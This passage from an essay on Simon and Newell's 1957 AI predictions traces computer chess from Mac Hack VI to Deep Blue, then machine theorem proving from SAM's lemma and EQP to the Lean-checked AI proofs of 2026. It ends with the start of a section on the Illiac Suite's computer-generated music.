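When the deadline came in November 1967, the strongest known chess program was Mac Hack VI, the one that beat Dreyfus. It played about as well as an average American tournament player. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT's AI laboratory, had begun writing it a year earlier.

Greenblatt entered Mac Hack in ordinary tournaments, and it became the first chess program with an official rating. On 21 January 1967 his colleagues took a 60-pound teletype by taxi to a Boston chess club and connected it by telephone to the laboratory's PDP-6 computer, as CASTAC's *MacHack VI* describes. The program drew one game that weekend and lost four. The tournament director wrote in a report that it had found "a couple of pretty combinations" but was "very weak in the endgame". Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reprints the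 report.

Its provisional rating after this event was 1239. The US Chess Federation listed it at 1338 in June and at 1493 later in the year, when the average rating was around 1500. By the end of 1967 it had won three games, drawn three and lost twelve, according to billwall's *MacHack Attack*. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt remembered one tournament in which it performed at about 1820, the level of a good club player.

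These numbers come from a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, should be

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.76 points a game. In June 1967 the federation rated the world champion, Tigran Petrosian, at 2660 (CHESS magazine, 1967), which was 1,167 points above Mac Hack's best rating of the year. The program's expected score against him was therefore about one point in 800 games.

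### Levy's bet

In 1968, some leading AI researchers still thought that about ten more years would be enough. That year McCarthy lost a friendly game in Edinburgh to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told Levy that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet McCarthy £500 that none would. According to *Computer Chess*, in Dr. Dobb's, Papert and two other researchers later took shares of McCarthy's side of the bet.

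Levy was a much weaker player than the world champion. Dr. Dobb's gives his rating as 2440, more than 200 points below Petrosian's. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as seeing "no point" in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he won the bet by beating Northwestern University's Chess 4.7, the best program of the day, 3½–1½. He first lost a match to a computer in December 1989, by 4–0, about eleven years later than McCarthy had forecast.

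### Searching every move

Mac Hack chose its moves much as Bernstein's program had, using about 50 heuristics to pick plausible ones. Greenblatt set it to consider 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at each of the next two and seven at the fifth, or 15 × 15 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 127,575 lines of play. He thought an earlier MIT program had failed partly because it considered only one move at the fourth ply, which added "almost pure noise".

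The weakness of this approach is that a strong opponent needs only one mistake to win. If a program's heuristics leave out a necessary move on average once in every 20 turns, the chance that it gets through a 40-move game without such an omission is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. Better heuristics reduce the risk, but somebody has to devise, write and debug them. Greenblatt considered debugging the most important factor in a program's strength.

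According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, the Northwestern programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, stopped limiting their program's search to plausible moves in 1973 and rewrote it to examine every legal one. With 30 legal moves in each position, such a search reaches 30^2 = 900 positions after a move and a reply, and 30^6 = 729 million after three moves by each side. Bernstein's program had examined about 2,400 positions in eight minutes, or five a second. At that speed, examining 729 million positions would have taken more than four and a half years.

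With alpha-beta pruning, once a chess program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an earlier candidate, it can skip the rest. If each position has 30 legal moves and the program always looks at the best ones first, it needs to examine all 30 moves for one side but only one good reply for the other. The work then grows thirtyfold with every two plies instead of every ply, so searching three moves by each side takes about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million.

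Pruning reduces the number of branches at each ply from 30 to roughly its square root, about 5.5. Greenblatt's figures were similar, with 36 moves in an average position and a sixfold growth in work per ply. Programs reduced the number a little further by storing positions they had already searched in a table, since different move orders often lead to the same position. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* notes that Mac Hack had such a table in 1967.

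Pruning works well only if the program examines good moves early, so programmers still needed heuristics to order the moves. A wrong guess about the order only wasted time, whereas a selective program could lose the game by rejecting a good move as implausible. Pruning itself was an algorithm guaranteed to give the same answer as a full search of the same depth, though the guarantee did not extend beyond that depth.

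A program that searched everything also improved whenever it ran on a faster computer, without anyone adding chess knowledge. The early Northwestern programs played at about a 1600 level. In 1976 Chess 4.5 won all five of its games in a section for players rated 1600 to 1799, and in February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open. The program's rating rose to about 1900 on the CDC Cyber 176, a new and much faster machine.

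### Machines built for chess

Researchers next built computers specifically for chess. In 1980 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built Belle, which had special circuits for the game and became the first of the leading machines discussed here to reach a master's rating of 2200. Berliner, who had laughed at the 1957 prediction, led a team at Carnegie Mellon that built another chess machine, Hitech. Its circuits also recognised patterns of pieces, so it had more chess knowledge than its rivals.

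Most of the ratings below come from *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), a report from Berliner's team. They are on the American scale, which differs slightly from the international one.

| Date | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1493 |
| Early 1970s | Northwestern's early versions | about 1600 |
| Late 1970s | Chess 4.6 | about 1900 |
| By 1983 | Belle | 2203 |
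| October 1985 | Hitech | 2233 |
| July 1988 | Hitech | 2405 |
| About 1993 | Deep Thought II | over 2550 |

In 1988, Hitech was still much weaker than top human players. In its rated games over the previous year, it had beaten all 15 opponents below master level but scored only one point in eight games against the top 50 players in the United States. According to the report, this was because a machine tends to remain inferior to any class of players who can see further ahead than it can.

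Three graduate students at the same university had meanwhile built a faster machine, Deep Thought, which examined about 750,000 positions a second. In November 1988 it shared first place in a strong tournament in California and beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. No computer had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament before. Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, beat Deep Thought in both games they played in October 1989. IBM then hired members of the team to build a successor, which became Deep Blue.

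At a computing conference in 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Forecasts that extended past rating trends did better. Berliner's team calculated that programs had gained about 45 rating points a year since Mac Hack and that a computer would be world champion by 1998 if this continued. Dr. Dobb's later used annual gains of 40 points for computers and two for the best humans, and the two lines crossed in 1997.

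Unlike Simon in 1957, these forecasters had a measured rate of progress on a scale that covered both programs and the human champion. They were also lucky, because progress could have slowed as programs improved. Dr. Dobb's suggested that searching an extra ply might add 250 points to a weak program's rating but only about 100 to a master-level program's. The magazine still predicted faster progress than the straight line implied, with Deep Blue examining a billion positions a second and perhaps beating Kasparov in 1994. The machine was slower than planned, and its first match against Kasparov took place in 1996.

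### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Thought and then on Deep Blue, described the machine in an interview for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. It combined an IBM supercomputer with 480 special processors that did nothing but chess, and it chose a move roughly as follows:

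1. If the position was in its library of openings, which grandmasters had helped to choose, it could play a move from there.
2. Otherwise the supercomputer carried out the first part of the search and handed the positions it reached to the chess processors.
3. The processors searched further and gave each final position a score, based on the pieces and on patterns such as the arrangement of the pawns.
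4. The supercomputer collected the scores and chose the move with the best result against good play.

The search normally went six to eight moves deep for each side, or 12 to 16 plies. It followed certain kinds of continuation much further, in some lines to 20 moves or more.

Deep Blue searched between 100 and 200 million positions a second, depending on the type of position, according to Campbell. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, includes both ends of this range. Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster, gives the speed as 200 million positions a second. Simon and Toshinori Munakata give 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move, or 100 million a second.

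The difference mattered less than it seems. Simon and Munakata estimated that Deep Blue's search had only four or five effective branches at each ply. With 4.5 branches, doubling the speed adds about 0.46 of a ply (log 2 / log 4.5) to the search depth. The Deep Blue team's rule of thumb was that a tenfold increase in speed added 200 rating points, so doubling the speed would add about 60.

IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed between the two matches. It also added circuits that recognised more features of a position, and grandmasters spent the year playing against the machine to find its weaknesses. The improvement in the score, from two points to three and a half, corresponds to about 180 rating points, three times what the extra speed should have brought. Six games are far too few to measure this reliably, but Campbell credited the new chess knowledge with part of the improvement, and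 Simon emphasised its role.

Deep Blue still had little in common with the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed. Theirs examined a few dozen positions and played the first move that was good enough, while Deep Blue examined billions and played the best move it found. Simon and Munakata thought that human players almost certainly never consider more than 1,000 branches before a move, except when following known openings. If so, Deep Blue looked at about 18 million times as many.

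Like human players, Deep Blue followed some lines more deeply than others, and its designers had taken its openings and its scoring of positions from human chess. But this selectivity supplemented an enormous search rather than replacing it. Campbell contrasted the human way of playing, based on patterns and intuition, with the machine way, which was "very search intensive". In 1957 Simon and Newell had expected heuristics to make such intensive search unnecessary.

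### Speed and better programs

Bernstein's program examined five positions a second and Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million, making Deep Blue 20 to 40 million times as fast. With 5.5 branches at each ply, that increase in speed allows a search about ten plies deeper. Bernstein's program looked four plies ahead, so Deep Blue should have searched about 14, which is in the middle of the range Campbell gave.

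The same figures show why ten years was too short. A 20-million-fold increase over 40 years is a doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, ten years bring about a 65-fold increase, enough to search two to three plies deeper. Deep Blue's special processors and IBM's budget account for some of the gain, so ordinary computers improved more slowly. A forecaster who expected the championship to depend on search would have had little reason to choose 1967.

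Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much speed contributed by comparing the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each one used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, close to the Deep Blue team's figure of 200. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength, and they attributed the other 12 per cent to other factors, such as better algorithms.

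This probably understates how much the algorithms contributed. Programs and computers improved over the same years, so a program with more computing power usually had better methods too. A calculation that relates strength to power alone will attribute some of the gains from those methods to power. For example, if every new computer had come with program improvements worth 100 points, the calculation would have attributed those points to the computer.

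A cleaner test is to run a new program on an old machine. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 486 processor, a common desktop chip in 1994. Deep Blue used 480 special processors to reach that level in 1997. Better methods could therefore make up for a large difference in hardware.

This also gives a rough estimate of whether any program could have won the title in 1967. A 486 of that type carried out perhaps 70 million instructions a second. Greenblatt put the PDP-6 at about 125,000, some 560 times slower. At 200 to 242 rating points for each factor of ten in speed, the modern program would lose 550 to 670 points on the older machine. That would take it from Kasparov's level of about 2800 down to between 2130 and 2250, around the strength of Belle, and Petrosian, the world champion in 1967, would have beaten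 it easily.

The fastest computer of 1967, the CDC 6600, comes closer. It ran about three million instructions a second, so the loss would be around 300 points and the program would play at about 2500. That is still some 160 points below Petrosian, so it would score a little under 30 per cent against him. The estimate does not account for the small memories of the time, which a modern program would have needed a lot of work to fit into, and it compares ratings from different scales and decades. But it suggests that the hardware of 1967 was probably too slow for a program to play at world champion level, even with software from half a century later, though it might have been close.

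Nobody in 1967 could have written such a program anyway. Programmers improve modern chess programs by running huge numbers of test games and keeping the changes that win more often, but at Mac Hack's speed of about ten positions a second, a single tournament game took hours. The better algorithms came partly from faster computers, which is another reason it is hard to divide the credit between the two.

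### Beating the champion and being champion

On the lenient reading, which concerns only playing strength, Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction in May 1997, 29 and a half years after the deadline.

The match was close, though, and Kasparov accused IBM of cheating. IBM declined his request for a rematch. Seirawan thought that Kasparov had prepared poorly and did not understand the machine's weaknesses. Campbell himself had expected a draw. A result of 3½–2½ is also weak evidence that one player is better. If two players are equal and draw half their games, each has about a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match.

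Programs on ordinary desktop computers removed the doubt in 2005 and 2006 by decisively beating leading players, including Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion. Someone who requires clear superiority, and not just one won match, might date the achievement to those years, which would make the prediction 38 or 39 years late.

On a strict reading, the prediction requires a computer to have been world champion, and none has. The 1997 match was not for the title. The title was also in dispute, because Kasparov had left the international chess federation, FIDE, in 1993 to set up a rival organisation, and FIDE recognised Anatoly Karpov as champion. To become champion in the usual way, Deep Blue would have had to get through qualifying events against many different opponents. IBM retired the machine, so this was never tested. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a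 message to an online discussion list, doubted that Deep Blue could have done it, because IBM had prepared it specifically for Kasparov. That seems too pessimistic, given that the much slower Deep Thought had already shared first place in a field of grandmasters.

Simon's clause about the rules complicates the strict reading. Chess organisers did not bar computers from all competition. Mac Hack played in Boston as an honorary member of the national federation, and in 1988 Hitech became champion of Pennsylvania under rules that let a computer take the title but not the $400 prize. But American players could refuse to play a computer, and about a third of them did. The world championship was never opened to computers.

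Taken literally, the clause would excuse the prediction whenever the rules barred computers, however badly they played. Simon surely meant that a computer would be good enough to win the title and that only the rules might stop it. In November 1967 the best program was more than a thousand rating points too weak, so the prediction had failed on both the strict and the lenient readings. The rules have been the only obstacle since Kramnik's defeat in 2006, at the latest. No computer will satisfy the strict reading while the rules bar computers, but that is the one exception Simon allowed for.

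## Machine-discovered theorems, from the 1960s to the proofs of 2026

The prediction required a computer to discover and prove a theorem that was both new and important, and by November 1967 none had done so. Over the following decades, programs met various combinations of these four conditions. In 2026 AI systems proved so many famous conjectures that the remaining disagreement is mainly about what counts as "discovering" a theorem.

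Simon used "discover" to mean finding a proof, as in his first letter to Russell. But if the prediction used it that way, "discover and prove" would state one condition twice, so on the strict reading the computer must also come up with the statement. Mathematicians likewise credit one person with a conjecture and another with its proof.

### Resolution and SAM's lemma

After Wang's program beat the Logic Theorist, many researchers looked for methods with a guarantee. The most influential was resolution, which the logician J. Alan Robinson published in 1965. It copes with "all" and "some" as well as "and" and "or", and it needs only one rule. The program assumes that the target is false and draws consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it knows that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, and has to prove that 12 is even:

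1. For any x, either x is not a multiple of 4 or x is even. (known)
2. 12 is a multiple of 4. (known)
3. 12 is not even. (the target, denied)
4. 12 is not a multiple of 4. (from lines 1 and 3, with 12 for x)
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so 12 is even.

If a statement follows from the axioms, resolution will find the contradiction eventually. Nobody can tell in advance how long that will take, and if the statement doesn't follow, the program may run forever. The program can combine every new line with all the earlier ones, so on hard problems the programs of the 1960s soon ran out of time or memory.

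A system called SAM, for "semi-automated mathematics", came closest to fulfilling the theorem prediction before the deadline. A small company in Princeton built it so that a mathematician could watch a proof develop and intervene. In about 1966, a user of the fifth version noticed that one of its intermediate formulas, since known as SAM's lemma, led immediately to the answer to an open question about lattices.

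A lattice is a collection of things with two operations. In one standard example the things are the lines and planes through a fixed point in space. Here a ∧ b is whatever a and b have in common, and a ∨ b is the smallest flat space containing both. Take any a and b, and choose r to share nothing but the fixed point with a ∨ b, and s to share nothing but the fixed point with a ∧ b. SAM's lemma then gives

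(r ∨ (s ∧ a)) ∧ (r ∨ (s ∧ b)) = r

This holds in every "modular" lattice, a large family that includes the example, and it is not hard to prove. Because r has nothing in common with a ∨ b, the left side equals r ∨ (s ∧ a ∧ b) by a standard theorem about modular lattices. The part in brackets is the fixed point, so the left side equals r.

SAM did better than almost every later program in one respect, because it stated and proved this new formula without being asked for it. But a lemma with a two-line proof isn't an important theorem, and a person had to recognize the formula's value. Wang's theorem-generating program had also been unable to recognize which results were valuable.

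### The four-colour theorem and AM

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem, whose importance nobody disputed. A student had asked in 1852 whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. In outline, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer checked that if a slightly smaller map could be coloured with four colours, the whole map could be too. Since any map with fewer countries needs at most four colours, the supposed five-colour map cannot exist.

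The computer spent about 1,200 hours on the checking, which was far too long for people to do by hand. But the plan for the proof came from Appel, Haken and their predecessors, and the question was more than a century old.

Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he wrote at Stanford and also described in 1976, did more or less the reverse. It began with about a hundred basic ideas about sets and some 250 heuristics for inventing new ideas and judging how interesting they were. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases, which led AM from the idea of a number's divisors to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. It then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in just one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

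AM was much closer to Simon's theory than resolution was, because heuristics guided its search. Its best conjectures were important but already known, the second from a letter of 1742, and AM could not prove anything. Critics also found it hard to tell how much the program had discovered and how much Lenat had read into its output. This resembles Dreyfus's complaint about the planning program whose designers had sorted its operations in advance.

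### EQP and the Robbins problem

Many people say the prediction came true in October 1996, when a program called EQP settled a question about Boolean algebra. William McCune wrote EQP at Argonne National Laboratory, where researchers had worked on resolution and its successors since the 1960s.

Boolean algebra is propositional logic written as algebra. Read x + y as "x or y" and n(x) as "not x". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins proposed that three equations contain the whole subject. Two of them allow the terms of a sum to change order and grouping, and the third is

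n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The equation is easy to confirm in ordinary logic, where its left side means "x or y, and also x or not y", which is true exactly when x is true. The hard part was proving the converse, that anything which obeys the three equations also obeys all the other laws of Boolean algebra.

EQP looked for a proof by combining equations. If it knew that n(n(x)) = x and that n(y) + y = 1, for example, it could put n(x) for y and obtain x + n(x) = 1. Its search went like this:

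1. Take two short equations from the list and look for substitutions that make one side of the first match some part of the second.
2. Replace the matching part to get a new equation.
3. Simplify this with the equations already on the list, and discard it if it is a repeat or longer than a set limit.
4. Otherwise add it to the list and start again, until some equation contradicts the denial of the target.

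The length limit was a heuristic, since a proof might need one of the discarded equations. McCune tried several settings. The successful run took about eight days on a workstation, and the proof was short enough for mathematicians to check by hand.

Before the search began, Steve Winker, who had worked on the problem with the Argonne group, had shown that it would be enough to find two elements c and d with c + d = c, or with a somewhat weaker property. This gave EQP a simpler target than the full laws of Boolean algebra, but no one supplied the steps to that target or had any idea what they would be.

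Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an online discussion list, called EQP's proof the closest match he could think of for the theorem prediction. According to Argonne's press release, which he quoted, the problem had puzzled mathematicians for over 60 years and defeated some great ones. The main reason for choosing 1996 is that EQP found a proof that able people had looked for and missed, whereas earlier programs had proved easy theorems or done the arithmetic for human proofs.

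Sullivan also noted that the program did not "discover" the theorem, because Robbins had already stated it. The theorem's importance is also open to question. The problem was well known because it was easy to state and hard to solve, and mathematicians have found little use for the answer.

### Models that propose and programs that check

The later progress came from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Programs like EQP did not go on to prove a series of famous conjectures. Language models can write mathematics much as they write anything else, but they also wrote convincing nonsense, so researchers paired them with a proof checker.

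Lean is the best-known of these checkers. It is a programming language in which a statement and its proof are both code, and a small central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. A model proving that the sum of two even numbers is even might begin by writing the numbers as 2j and 2k, which Lean accepts because that is what "even" means. If the model next writes that the sum is 2jk, Lean reports an error. The model can then try 2(j + k), which Lean accepts, and the proof is finished. On a hard problem, a model may make thousands of wrong attempts, all of which Lean rejects.

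In July 2024, two AI systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean and had learned by trying to prove millions of statements and keeping the proofs Lean accepted. People first had to translate the contest problems into Lean. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 contest in ordinary mathematical prose. The problem setters already knew the answers, so none of these proofs established anything new.

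Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found something new in May 2025. It used language models to rewrite computer programs, scored each version, and kept the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. Nobody had told it to aim for 48, so it arguably discovered the statement of the theorem as well as the proof, though the theorem is a small one.

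By the summer of 2026, models could write very long formal proofs with little help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a team of Claude agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and they finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was to translate known mathematics into Lean and fill in the details.

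### The theorems of 2026

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he did not think any human should get credit for the solution.

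On 8 September OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours found a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the problem, allows such a force in its official statement of it.

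How much people contributed to that proof is in dispute. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had opened up the approach that uses outside forces, and the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on it quietly. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. On either account, people posed the question. If Buckmaster is right, people also chose the method, and the agents used it to complete the proof.

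Two standard assumptions about algorithms were disproved in early October. The first concerned the 3SUM problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. The second was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network requires an exponent of 3. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The new exponent for 3SUM is 1.9992. For a million numbers this saves about 1 per cent of the steps, even ignoring overheads, so the result matters only because so many other results relied on the assumption.

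The next day OpenAI released several hundred results together. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that proof for as long as he had known her. She complained that the paper was almost impossible to read, but she found in it a "completely new bizarre code", a kind of construction that nobody in the field had used, so the system had evidently done more than combine published methods.

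Another of the October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann proposed the full hypothesis in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

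Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, and Alpöge did not publish them. Within a day, volunteers had checked the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

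1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers, some of them in other programming languages, accept the proof.

These checks settle whether the theorem is true without helping anyone to understand why.

Human work probably contributed more to this result than to any other of 2026. Alpöge spent months on it, chose the ideas to combine, and steered Claude to a setting where they might work. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine contrasted it with other recent results, which do not seem to have needed an expert guide. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

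Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of **VP ≠ VNP**, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both combine the same n! products, but the permanent has no minus signs. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find a 20 × 20 determinant in a few thousand steps, whereas the best known method for the permanent takes roughly twice as many steps with each extra row.

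Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bound in Anthropic's proof. The number of steps must grow at least as fast as

exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent on the right keeps growing as n does, so it eventually passes 3, 100 and any other fixed number. Researchers had treated the conjecture since the late 1970s as a "warmup" for proving P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution.

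Valiant posed the conjecture, but people seem to have contributed little to the proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

### Statements that no person had made

Almost all of these theorems prove or disprove something a person had already proposed, so they don't meet the first condition. Two results from the second half of 2026 come closer to meeting it.

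In August Anthropic asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not succeed, but in the attempt it proved a new result about the zeta function. The company called this result "the unintended byproduct of that original request". This resembles the story of SAM's lemma, except that Claude itself picked out the finding and offered to write it up. The result builds on earlier mathematicians' ideas, as most theorems do. It is much smaller than the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians have had little time to judge its importance.

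The other result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method students learn takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Strassen showed in 1969 that the exponent could be lower, and for more than fifty years mathematicians competed to reduce it further without knowing how low it could go. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with a thousand rows, n³ is a billion and n^(9/4) is about 5.6 million.

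This theorem answers an open-ended question posed by humans. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had doubted that, but he was surprised that the true value was a fraction, and more surprised that anyone could prove it was greater than 2. The number 9/4 therefore came from the machine. On the same evening OpenAI gave a similarly exact answer for the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split a signal into its frequencies. Transforming N data points takes about N√(log N) steps, whereas the standard method had needed N log N since the 1960s.

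OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical papers since May, so it is difficult to know how much its staff helped. Nobody has reported that they gave the model more than the question.

| Result | Source of the statement | Source of the proof | New? | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's lemma, about 1966 | program | program | yes | no |
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | a person, 1852 | people, with computer checking | yes | yes |
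| AM's conjectures, 1976 | program | none | no | yes |
| Robbins problem, 1996 | a person, 1930s | program, after Winker's work | yes | doubtful |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September 2026 | people | AI; human part disputed | yes | yes |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, October 2026 | people, who assumed the opposite | AI, then two people | yes | yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | a person, 1859 | AI and a mathematician | yes | yes |
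| VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | a person, 1979 | AI | yes | yes |
| Matrix exponent 9/4, November 2026 | AI, for a human question | AI | yes | yes |

### Two dates and two methods

On the lenient reading, EQP fulfilled the prediction in October 1996, almost 29 years after the deadline and seven months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. That reading is somewhat generous about both the theorem's importance and who stated it. If a person may supply the statement but mathematicians must regard the theorem as important, 2026 is probably a better date. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in May is a reasonable candidate, and the Navier–Stokes proof in September is a safer one.

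On the strict reading, the best date for the prediction's fulfilment is 24 November 2026, when OpenAI proved the value of the matrix exponent, 59 years after the deadline and 69 years after the talk. One could argue for 6 October, when the company showed that an exponent of 9/4 was achievable, but that was a new record in a long competition and might have been beaten again. It seems too demanding to say that a machine must choose its own question to discover anything, since most human mathematicians work on questions they got from someone else. A reader who does require this would have to rely on Claude's August result and wait for mathematicians to assess it.

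EQP and the systems of 2026 used different methods. EQP, in the tradition of Wang and Robinson, applied a few mechanical rules in an enormous number of small steps and made no attempt to imitate a mathematician. The systems of 2026 are in one way closer to what Simon described. A language model's proposals shorten the search for a proof without guaranteeing one, so they are heuristics by his definition, and the checker verifies the proof. But Newell and Simon had expected to learn the heuristics by studying how people solve problems, and then to write them into programs one at a time. The models of 2026 learned theirs by training on a vast amount of human writing and on their own attempts, and nobody could list them.

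## Music and psychology, the two predictions without a clear test

The predictions about music and psychology had no agreed test comparable to a chess championship or a mathematical proof. Simon later counted both predictions as successes. Whether he was right depends largely on which critics one consults and on what one accepts as a psychological theory in the form of a program.

### Random notes and rules of counterpoint

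The computer music Simon mentioned in the talk was the *Illiac Suite*, a piece for string quartet from the University of Illinois. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the university's computer, ILLIAC, to study long molecules such as rubber. Their program built a molecule from random steps and rejected any step that returned to an occupied point. They began adapting this method to music in September 1955, as *Experimental Music* (Hiller and Isaacson, 1959) describes.

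In the simplest case, the computer generated random numbers from 0 to 14, one for each white note in a range of two octaves. It then checked each note against rules of counterpoint, the art of combining melodies. Hiller and Isaacson programmed 16 such rules, mostly from a 1725 textbook based on the style of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. One rule says that after a leap, the melody must repeat the note or move by a single step. Another limits the melody to a range of one octave. Suppose a melody starts on middle C, which is number 7:

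1. The computer generates 11, the G above. This is a leap, but a permitted one, so it keeps the note.
2. It generates 3, the F below middle C. This would be a second leap and would exceed the octave, so it rejects the note.
3. It generates 13, a B. This is also a leap, so it rejects the note.
4. It generates 12, an A. This is one step above G, so it keeps the note.

After the leap to G, only three of the 15 notes were allowed, so each try had a one in five chance of success. The computer made up to 50 tries before it erased the piece and started again. It would fail 50 times in a row only about once in 70,000 times. But with four instruments, each note also had to fit the other three, and sometimes no note did.

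The first movement consists of short melodies and settings made in this way. The second starts with random notes and adds the rules a few at a time, until the counterpoint is essentially correct. The third also uses the black notes and adds rhythm, loudness and instructions such as plucking the strings. The fourth replaces the rules with probabilities that favour some intervals over others. Simon told his audience that ILLIAC used, "I believe, the counterpoint of Palestrina", which was true of about half the suite.

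Hiller and Isaacson chose the tempos, the metres and the overall plan themselves, but they did not pick out the best of the computer's music. For the first movement, for instance, they took every tenth melody it produced, because they wanted "average rather than superior results". They called the suite a "laboratory notebook" and wrote that their main aim was not to create a work of art. Leaving the weaker music in made the suite a more honest experiment but a worse test of Simon's prediction, since human composers throw away their dull ideas.

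As evidence that the music was good, Simon cited an unnamed "competent judge" who had found it "aesthetically interesting". The prediction required more than one critic to find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music, and a critic can find a piece interesting without thinking it beautiful.

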